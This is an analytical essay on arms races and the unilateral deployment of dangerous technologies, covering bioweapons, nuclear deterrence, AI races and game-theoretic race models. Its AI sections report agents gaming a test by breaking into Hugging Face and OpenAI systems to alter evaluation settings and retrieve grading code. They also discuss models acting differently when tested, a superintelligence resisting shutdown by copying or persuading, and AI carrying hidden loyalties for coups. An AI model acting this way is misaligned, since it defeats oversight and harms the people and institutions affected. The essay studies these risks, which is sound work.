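# Unilateral deployment of a dangerous technology in an arms race, and the political instability that follows

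## The scenario and the terms needed to describe it

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons or military technology in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Unilateral deployment occurs when one state in such a race puts a technology into operational service without the agreement of the rivals it affects. A missile on its launcher, a submarine on patrol and an AI system that runs a country's air defences are all deployed, even if they never harm anyone.

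Unilateral deployment matters most when the technology is both powerful and risky. The state that deploys it may gain great power over the others, at least for a while, and may also cause a war or a disaster. Students of international relations worked on parts of this problem throughout the Cold War, and artificial intelligence has revived it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the mere prospect of global dominance for whoever develops the technology first could set off intense competition between the United States and China.

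### Five steps

The scenario runs as follows.

1. Two or more states develop the same technology, each partly because the others are doing so.
2. One of them gets ahead, or believes that it has.
3. That state deploys, without its rivals' consent and perhaps before anyone understands the risks well.
4. The rivals respond. They can copy the technology, look for a counter to it, bargain, sabotage it or attack.
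5. The states settle into a new balance, or relations break down into crisis, war or the collapse of agreements that had kept the peace.

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought is a mild example of the sequence. Several navies were planning ships armed almost entirely with heavy guns when Britain commissioned the first in December 1906. It outclassed every older battleship afloat, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany laid down its first ships of the new type within a year, and the two countries continued to compete in building them. Historians still disagree about how much this naval race contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914.

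No step guarantees the next, since a leader can hold back and rivals can decide that a new weapon is not worth a quarrel. The defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes that even the first step, an arms race, describes AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports his argument that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon one can count, and that military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth rates that mark real arms races. Rendall and colleagues, who do fear a race, concede that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. A US congressional commission, however, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, so there may be only one country committed to racing. The scenario would still matter in that case, because a state can deploy early out of fear of a rival that is hardly trying.

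### What counts as deployment, and as danger

Developing a technology means making it work. Testing it means trying it under controlled conditions, deploying it means putting it into service, and using it means applying it to its purpose, which for a weapon is to harm or coerce an enemy. Outsiders can often tell these stages apart for nuclear weapons, because seismographs abroad detect underground tests and satellite photographs show missile silos. Newer technologies give outsiders much less evidence of which stage they have reached.

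In biotechnology, a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow a pathogen for weapons in much the same tanks, and the building looks the same from the air. In robotics, a drone that a pilot steers and a drone that picks its own targets may differ only in software. A state could test that software on a few aircraft and then install it across the fleet overnight, and a rival that counts aircraft would not detect the change.

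An AI laboratory may still be testing a model that already writes code for its successor. Rendall and colleagues call the role of coding agents in AI engineering crucial. Such a model is in service even if no product has been released, and this internal use may be the most important deployment if it speeds up work on the next system. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A rival may therefore fail to notice a deployment, or react to one that has not happened.

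The word "dangerous" also has more than one meaning. A technology can be dangerous to rivals because it can destroy their forces or coerce them. It can be dangerous to the deployer, as poison gas is when the wind turns. And it can be dangerous to everyone, as a contagious engineered pathogen or a superintelligence that escaped human control would be. A single technology can be dangerous in all three ways. Danger to rivals is usually the reason to deploy it, while danger to the deployer is a reason to wait. Danger to everyone is also a reason to wait, but a weaker one than it should be, because a government that considers only its own interests will count only its own share of the harm.

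### Deterrence, attack and stability

A state that arms purely for its own safety can leave everyone less safe. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so they arm as well, and the first state then has more to fear than before. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem at about the same time. Scharre thinks the AI competition looks more like a security dilemma than a true arms race.

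Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When attack has the advantage and outsiders can't tell the difference, even states content with what they have will be tempted to act aggressively. A state can protect itself without alarming anyone if defence has the advantage and its preparations are recognisably defensive. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the vaccine plant, the drone fleet or the AI laboratory is meant for attack or defence. There is also no agreement on which side has the advantage. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons, while *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* allows that current evidence may favour defence. Some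 scholars reject Jervis's test altogether, arguing that most weapons can be used for either purpose.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering a nuclear first strike. If both sides have this capability, neither can escape retaliation by striking first. A technology that could find hidden submarines or shoot down nearly every missile would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate without harming anyone, so a purely defensive deployment can frighten rivals as much as a new bomb.

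Frightened rivals may launch a preventive or a pre-emptive attack. A preventive attack is meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, and it comes when the rival is not about to strike. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a standard example. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports that Soviet nuclear planning in the 1960s relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. Deployment can invite a preventive attack while the lead is still growing, because the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength (the commitment problem). It can invite a pre-emptive attack later, in a crisis, if the new system makes going first look safer than waiting.

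"Stability" has several meanings. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to build or deploy new weapons. Acton defines both more narrowly, in terms of a state's fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A state with that fear can fire its own weapons within minutes or days, raise its forces' alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. On this view, crisis instability and arms-race instability arise from the same fear and differ in how quickly the state acts on it.

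The Soviet deployment in Cuba belongs in the middle of that range. In early 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton thinks this partly explains the decision to send two existing types of missile to Cuba. The deployment brought on the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, although nobody fired any of the missiles. The Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power at the time, so a state can deploy first in one place without leading the whole race.

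Ballistic-missile submarines, which were also deployed unilaterally and outside any treaty, had the opposite effect. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and until the last years of the Cold War their missiles were too inaccurate to threaten the other side's nuclear forces, so they protected the ability to retaliate without making a first strike more tempting. Acton argues that such unilateral decisions to build survivable forces did more than anything else to secure crisis stability. This is strong evidence against treating every unilateral deployment as dangerous. But the arms race continued, and the Soviet Union kept adding weapons long after it had a secure second strike, for reasons beyond the safety of its forces. Acton's narrow definition would exclude much of that build-up. Under the broader one, the arms race had not become more stable, even though crises had.

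Political stability within a state is a government's ability to keep order and hand over power without violence. It is separate from stability between states. Suppose a ruler deploys robots to do the work of soldiers and police. Repression gets easier because the ruler no longer depends on thousands of people being willing to follow orders. But foreign submarines stay as well hidden as before, and no other state has a new reason to attack first. Conversely, a new missile may alarm foreign governments without changing domestic politics.

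Surprise attacks, peacetime accidents and the spread of technology to small groups can resemble unilateral deployment, but they are distinct from it. A surprise attack is a use of force and does not require new weapons. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with aircraft and torpedoes, which the United States also had. A peacetime accident, such as the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, requires neither a race nor a decision to get ahead of a rival. Technology can also spread to small groups such as the sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with no state behind it for others to deter. Any of these events can still occur as part of the scenario. For example, rivals might respond to a deployment with a surprise attack, or haste might cause an accident.

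### Whether arms races cause wars

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, held that the arms race had made war "inevitable". History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the peacemakers of 1919 agreed and gave the new League of Nations the task of promoting disarmament. The events of the 1930s then seemed to be evidence against Grey's view.

Political scientists have counted disputes between states to test whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes between states in an arms race had ended in war, against 3 of 71 other disputes. Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure, and objected that most of the result came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many pairs of states. Diehl's own count, in 1983, found 3 wars in 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 in 73 without, a difference that chance could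 easily explain. Susan Sample's 1997 reanalysis found a difference smaller than Wallace's but larger than Diehl's. Of 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars (26%), against 17 of 204 without one (8%). That difference is hard to attribute to chance, but nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not end in war.

Such a correlation may arise simply because states that hate each other both arm and fight. Sample later found the link outside established rivalries as well as inside them, while Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl reached a different conclusion. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found no short-run rise in conflict after spending went up. Governments tend to spend more when they expect a fight, which should have made spending look more dangerous than it is, so the absence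 of a rise is some evidence that spending does not cause conflict in the short run. Ten years later, a 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict relative to the average, mostly because there were fewer civil wars.

Benmelech and Monteiro found that military spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of states. When they also counted indirect conflict, such as one state backing the other's enemies, higher joint spending was associated with less conflict a decade later, but that result is based on only 61 conflicts. Military spending is also a poor measure of an arms race, since it can rise even when a state has no rival.

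Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether arming was a state's best option. If its surroundings required a build-up, then blaming the build-up for a later war mistakes a symptom for the cause. If domestic interests pushed the state into arming, the race itself does harm. This seems right, though it makes the question harder to answer by counting cases, because someone has to judge what each state needed. De Coning and Sandvik (2025), in *Preparing for the wrong war?*, fairly summarize the position that sustained build-ups raise the risk of war statistically, and that how much depends on conditions. None of these figures transfers directly to the first deployment of a new technology, because they measure budgets and build-ups, and a single deployment can change what a rival fears without changing either very much.

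### The comparison with an intelligence explosion

The AI version of the scenario predates the current AI boom. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman responded to a common argument that attempts to slow advanced AI would fail just as attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had, and asked where the two cases differ. An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of progress in which AI systems design better successors, which design better ones in turn. In a paper with Stuart Armstrong, Shulman argued that a race towards an intelligence explosion would differ from the nuclear race in how large a lead must be to matter, in the risk of accidents and in how hard it would be to check compliance with a treaty.

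The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet test of 1949 owed much to spies inside the Manhattan Project. A lead of several years did not let the United States keep its monopoly. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect drones and similar weapons to change this pattern, since a state that lags slightly can still fall back on nuclear weapons. They were concerned about AI speeding up research. If AI made research many times faster, a rival a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Whether a short lead could become this large depends on how much AI speeds up research. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that even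 superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures open to a nuclear-armed state.

Shulman and Armstrong distinguished the danger of developing a technology from the danger of deploying and using it. During development, the Manhattan Project's scientists wondered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis came only after the tests, too late to protect anyone. Because the estimated risk was so low, the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive military edge to avoid a global disaster. Shulman and Armstrong thought the risk of developing AI was far from negligible. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while only one state would get the benefits of winning, so racers would be tempted to trade safety for speed, and those most optimistic about the risk would tend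 to take the lead.

A treaty would then be more valuable than any nuclear agreement, but harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout each country. Other states can impose sanctions on a government they catch building nuclear bombs, but a government that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

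The point about hardware is now dated. Leading developers rely on data centres large enough for Rendall and colleagues to discuss them as targets for a military strike. Inspectors could find a building of that size fairly easily, but they would find it harder to establish what the computers inside are working on.

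## How the technology can harm the state that deploys it

A dangerous technology can harm the government that deploys it early, regardless of how rivals respond. The technology may physically escape, as a pathogen can. It may act against its operators' wishes, which is the main worry about advanced AI. Or it may work as designed, but someone may use it against the government that paid for it.

### Germ weapons and the Sverdlovsk release

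A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism, or a poison that comes from one, to harm people, animals or crops. A contagious disease can spread through the attacker's own army and then among civilians at home, whereas poison gas that blows back over the attacker's trenches eventually disperses. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, count only one large-scale use of biological weapons since 1900, by Japan against China during the Second World War. Historians report that many Japanese soldiers fell ill when they advanced into contaminated areas in 1942.

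A germ weapon can also escape before anyone uses it. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, heard a figure closer to 105, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. People who had worked in the programme later said the spores leaked because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

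Alibekov told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Nobody can check that estimate, but the wind clearly mattered. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the facility to the city's southern limit. Livestock had died along the same line farther south.

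The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. When Western newspapers reported an accident, the state news agency accused Washington of lying to spur the arms race, and Moscow kept foreign investigators out of the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American account of a leak and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the facts supported the Soviet one. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak, and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. As Russia's president, he admitted the truth in 1992. Meselson's team then got into Sverdlovsk, saw the autopsy material and reversed his earlier conclusion. In 1998 a Russian general responsible for biological defence still denied the leak and suggested that saboteurs had tried to frame the institute.

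The first people the weapon killed were Soviet citizens, in peacetime. Their government did not explain the deaths until thirteen years later, after the Soviet Union had ended. The concealment also protected the programme from public anger that might have stopped it. Yeltsin said that the head of the KGB had the production facilities in Sverdlovsk scrapped, but that the laboratories moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton report that the Soviet government set up a new plant in Kazakhstan to replace the lost output.

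### Losing control of AI

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for a state racing to build superintelligence: it may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the technology. They regard the third as new, while the first two could have happened in any earlier arms race. Their claim of novelty is somewhat too broad, since the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was also a loss of control, and Shulman and Armstrong had already discussed AI accidents. However, a superintelligent system, unlike any earlier weapon, could work out what its operators would do to recover control and act to prevent it.

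Rendall and colleagues start from the premise that people will build AI more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. An intelligence explosion could follow. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge sceptics who point out that good ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, an objection James Fearon develops in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. If an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would still have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, among people who want different things. This objection concerns the speed of change more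 than the arrival of superhuman AI. It still weakens the case for alarm, because a slow transition would give people more time to notice something going wrong.

The argument also requires that such an AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards results that stand in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also rewards behaviour regardless of the reasons behind it, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour after deployment. Current models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave once deployed.

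Some philosophers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that others dispute whether intelligent beings must converge on moral truths, and that an AI could recognise such truths without acting on them. Their reply seems right, because the optimistic view requires an AI both to arrive at moral truths and to act on them. A government that relied on this view would be risking a great deal on an unsettled philosophical question.

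An unintended goal is severely dangerous only if the AI also seeks power. Rendall and colleagues expect it to, because resources and survival are useful for achieving almost any goal. The AI would not have to be conscious or hostile. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but bears the ants no malice. The evidence that AI will seek power is thinner. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In the expert survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but that figure measures opinion and includes systems well short of superintelligence, which people might be able to contain. States may make the problem worse, because a government that wants more influence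 abroad will ask for AI that is good at gaining influence.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could simply switch off a superintelligent system that misbehaved, since being switched off would defeat almost any aim the system had. It could spread copies of itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or offer its services to a foreign government with little to lose. They also see a possible security dilemma between people and machines. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

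Fearon gives reasons to doubt that any AI could be so hard to resist. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a coin flip that a general makes in private, forecast events that depend on countless unobservable interactions, or rehearse a one-off operation against a nuclear arsenal. Fearon was writing about states that use AI against a nuclear-armed rival, but the same limits would apply to an AI acting for itself. He concedes that he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or extort the people in charge of the weapons. He also advises states to keep critical military systems off any network that an attacker could reach. This does not protect a state from an AI it has put in charge of those systems, because the AI already has the access that an outside attacker would need to gain.

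The final premise is that racing makes all this more likely. A race tempts competitors to trade safety for speed, as Shulman and Armstrong had pointed out. It also leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes rivals less willing to work together on the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the reverse in 2024, saying that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes that the leader wants to use its lead that way and that no rival attacks in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's point does show that a large lead could be safer than a small one, but it is a weaker argument for entering a race, because nobody can guarantee a large lead in advance.

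Rendall and colleagues also criticise Fearon for asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. They treat his question as a reason for discounting the threat, and answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They seem to read too much into the question. Fearon says in the same chapter that he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, and he objects that policy becomes impossible to discuss if people may assume a machine can do anything. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, is more dismissive. He sets aside the possibility of AI taking over military forces on a large scale and starting wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term, but he gives no argument for this view.

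### The break-ins of 2026

Some of the evidence for these premises now comes from real incidents. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

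Five agents also built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to a company account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

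The incident is fairly strong evidence for the premise about unintended goals, because OpenAI wanted to measure a skill and many of the agents sought information about the scoring instead. The incident also shows that isolation can fail and that agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not plan. It is weaker evidence that AI will seek power. The agents gained access to other people's computers, but apparently for a narrow purpose, and METR's findings about their motives do not suggest that they wanted to escape human control permanently. They were also far less capable than the superintelligence that Rendall and colleagues fear.

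A company was testing these agents, and no state had deployed them. Military use could be safer in some respects and more dangerous in others. An army can keep its systems off the internet and put an officer in charge of each operation. But a cyber command would give its agents this kind of task with real targets, and an agent that entered a foreign network by mistake could appear to be carrying out a deliberate attack. The public knows a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in because the victim was another company and METR was able to investigate within weeks. A secret military programme would not face such scrutiny. The comparison with Sverdlovsk suggests that a government might hide a similar failure for years, and that others in the same government might not hear of it.

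### Coups and subversion

An AI that always obeys its commander would avoid the dangers described in the previous two subsections, but it would make a coup easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that taking power by force has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the protection that such refusals provide, even in an established democracy.

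A head of state or senior commander could seize power openly by replacing people with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. The leaders of an AI project could do it secretly, for example by building military robots with a hidden loyalty, which would pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. If AI systems were designing their successors by then, each generation might pass the loyalty on to the next. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues imagine these officials using the systems' superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain enough power to take over.

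An arms race would make each of these easier to justify, because officials could defend a single secret project, or the hurried replacement of soldiers, as the only way to stay ahead of a rival. This undercuts the common argument that a state must race because a dictatorship might otherwise get superintelligence first and make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues agree that this fear is reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Fearon argues that if AI did confer godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust their own government with them.

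Several checks could stop a coup of this kind. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, which would have to apply to their own executives too. Auditors would search AI systems for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one product could not give someone control of the whole army. Developers would also share their most advanced systems with several institutions, so that no single office has sole access to their capabilities. These checks have to be in place before deployment, because afterwards the people they restrain may be strong enough to remove them.

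One drawback of these checks is that a commander does not fully control a robot that refuses unlawful orders, so generals may not want to fight a war with it. But research that makes AI reliably obedient also has a drawback. It reduces the danger of losing control of the AI, but gives a would-be dictator a better tool. The solution is presumably an AI that obeys only lawful orders, but someone has to decide what the law requires in a crisis, and a leader who is planning a coup will usually claim that his orders are lawful.

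How soon any of this could happen depends on how far a state has automated its forces, because a coup needs the cooperation of some soldiers as long as the military relies mostly on humans. Fearon's point about factories and military routines applies here too, since building a robot army would involve many people, some of whom would have a chance to object. A secret loyalty would be harder to stop this way because only a few people need to know of it.

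Fearon expects the more serious political harm to come from what he calls mass subversion by individuals and small groups. AI would help almost anyone design effective influence campaigns, which would spread distrust until governments and societies could no longer act together on common problems, including those AI creates. He thinks the trend is already visible in social media, which in the more democratic countries has mainly divided people into groups with their own versions of reality. He thinks AI is more likely to increase scepticism and division than to persuade a large majority of people to believe whatever its master wanted, an idea he considers fanciful.

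This is Fearon's guess, and he adds that the damage could occur even if AI contributed little, so it is hard to say how much worse deployment would make it. If he is right, the first state to deploy could lose part of the technology's benefit through its effects at home, because a government needs some public trust to turn a new technology into factories, medicines or weapons. The remedy is not obvious. Sharing powerful AI among several institutions protects against a coup, but it makes subversion easier if the systems then leak to the public.

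### Whether danger to oneself restrains states

The best example of a state appearing to hold back for fear of harm at home is the American renunciation of biological weapons. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced germ weapons (Tucker and Mahan 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all deadly ones. The American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to the review *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The government extended the ban to toxins in February 1970 and destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, but it continued to work on defences.

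Nixon said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause epidemics around the world. By his account, the United States gave up a working weapon because it could not control the effects, and it did so without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

Nixon also had other motives. The US State Department's Office of the Historian describes the announcement as a step towards getting the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical weapons in war. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's (2013) summary of Tucker and Mahan's study attributes the decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Above all, the United States had nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus observe that Britain, France and the United States all abandoned germ weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.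 A country with a large nuclear arsenal also had little to gain from showing poorer states that a cheaper means of mass killing would work. Nixon could therefore avoid the danger without giving up much.

The Soviet Union faced the same biological hazards as the United States and also had a nuclear arsenal, but it kept its germ weapons even after joining the treaty that banned them. It responded to the deaths at Sverdlovsk by moving production elsewhere. Neither the danger to its own people nor the availability of nuclear weapons was enough to make it stop, so the difference between the two countries must lie partly in politics. American officials had to defend their programme in public and before Congress, while Soviet officials could hide theirs even from Yeltsin, who ran the region where the accident happened.

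Cross and Carus consider it highly unlikely that advances in biology will set off an arms race in germ weapons. Only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since the beginning of the twentieth century, and the number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. In April 2025 the US government attributed offensive programmes to Russia and North Korea and expressed lesser suspicions about Iran and China. Even if all four had programmes, the total would be historically low. Other states have also not begun programmes in response to years of Russian allegations about American germ weapons, although a simple version of the security dilemma predicts that they would.

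Their main explanation is that these weapons are not much use. They argue that this explains state behaviour better than moral revulsion does, because governments are happy to ban weapons they do not want. The weapons are of little use partly because they endanger the attacker. Cross and Carus think fear of unpredictable and indiscriminate effects has long dissuaded countries from pursuing them, and that the COVID-19 pandemic has probably strengthened that fear. They write that nobody except a hypothetical apocalyptic group has an interest in releasing a lethal pathogen on a large scale. Fearon also lists the difficulty of keeping one's own population healthy as an obstacle to use, alongside mutual deterrence and arms control, but finds no consensus about why armies have not used germ weapons more.

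Cross and Carus themselves report evidence that weakens the argument from low numbers. They write that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret programmes, and that American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet one, which employed tens of thousands of people. If agencies could miss part of the largest programme in history, their counts cannot establish that the number of programmes today is at an all-time low. The rarity of large-scale use is better evidence, since an epidemic is harder to hide than a laboratory, but it does not show which of several causes is responsible.

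Cross and Carus do expect small, covert uses of germ weapons, in assassinations, sabotage or attacks on crops, which carry much less risk to the attacker. The danger of infecting their own side seems to push states towards uses they think they can control, so they would be less restrained if they came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could control a larger attack. The danger also restrains only those people who know about it and have the authority to stop the work. Many programmes began without much thought about consequences. Scientific advisers persuaded governments that germs could become weapons and looked for a military purpose afterwards. The German SS even pursued offensive germ weapons against Hitler's explicit orders.

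These conditions are less favourable for AI. When Washington gave up germ weapons, it could still rely on nuclear weapons, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will see no substitute for it. Everybody understands that diseases spread, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of the danger. The 2026 break-ins may supply some of that evidence, though they did far less damage than an epidemic would. The threat of a coup may not deter the person who makes the decision, since a ruler who intends to command a loyal robot army has a strong reason to deploy it. Restraint would have to come from the legislators, judges and officers who stand to lose power, and they may learn what the system can do only after it is in service.

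## Why a state deploys first despite the danger

A government that understands a technology's dangers can still deploy it first because it fears what will happen if a rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that fear is a good enough reason to deploy first.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states are developing the same technology, and each must choose whether to be cautious or to race, which means deploying sooner with fewer precautions. A state that races always beats a cautious one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If both are cautious, there is no risk of disaster, but if at least one races, a disaster occurs with probability d. A state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e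 = 0, it does not care who wins safely, and when e = 1, it considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If both states are cautious, each gets 1 half the time and 1 − e the other half, which averages 1 − e/2. A state that races against a cautious rival gets 1 − d. Caution therefore holds only if 1 − e/2 is at least 1 − d, or e is at most 2d.

If racing carries a 30% chance of disaster and e = 0.5, mutual caution is worth 0.75 to each state and racing against a cautious rival is worth 0.70, so a state that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. At e = 0.8, the technology is just as dangerous, but the states mind losing more. Mutual caution is then worth only 0.60 while racing is still worth 0.70, so a state will race even if it trusts its rival to be careful.

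| A state's payoff when d = 0.3 | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, e = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Racing, e = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Cautious, e = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Racing, e = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

If one state races, the other does better by racing too, as long as there is any enmity (e > 0) and disaster is not certain (d < 1). It gets (1 − d)(1 − e/2) if it races and (1 − d)(1 − e) if it stays cautious. The racer has already created the danger, so the other state's caution can't prevent it and only lets the racer win.

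At e = 0.8 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet when both race each gets 0.42 instead of the 0.60 it would get if both were cautious. At e = 0.5 the game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise makes restraint conditional on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained. In the e = 0.5 example, a state needs to be about 78% sure that its rival will be cautious, because it loses 0.175 by trusting a rival that races and 0.05 by racing against a cautious one.

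The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful. If having two racers raised the risk of disaster above 53%, a state with e = 0.5 would do better to stay cautious and let the other state win.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are the same as in the two-state game. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but when μ is low, the teams are so close in capability that a small reduction in safety is enough to decide it.

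The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Greater enmity e lowers safety. So does each extra team, because the added danger matters to a team only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

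If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety below the leader's by the full gap. This is no longer worthwhile once the leader has lowered its own safety to the gap divided by e, the enmity between the teams. A leader with a close rival therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead.

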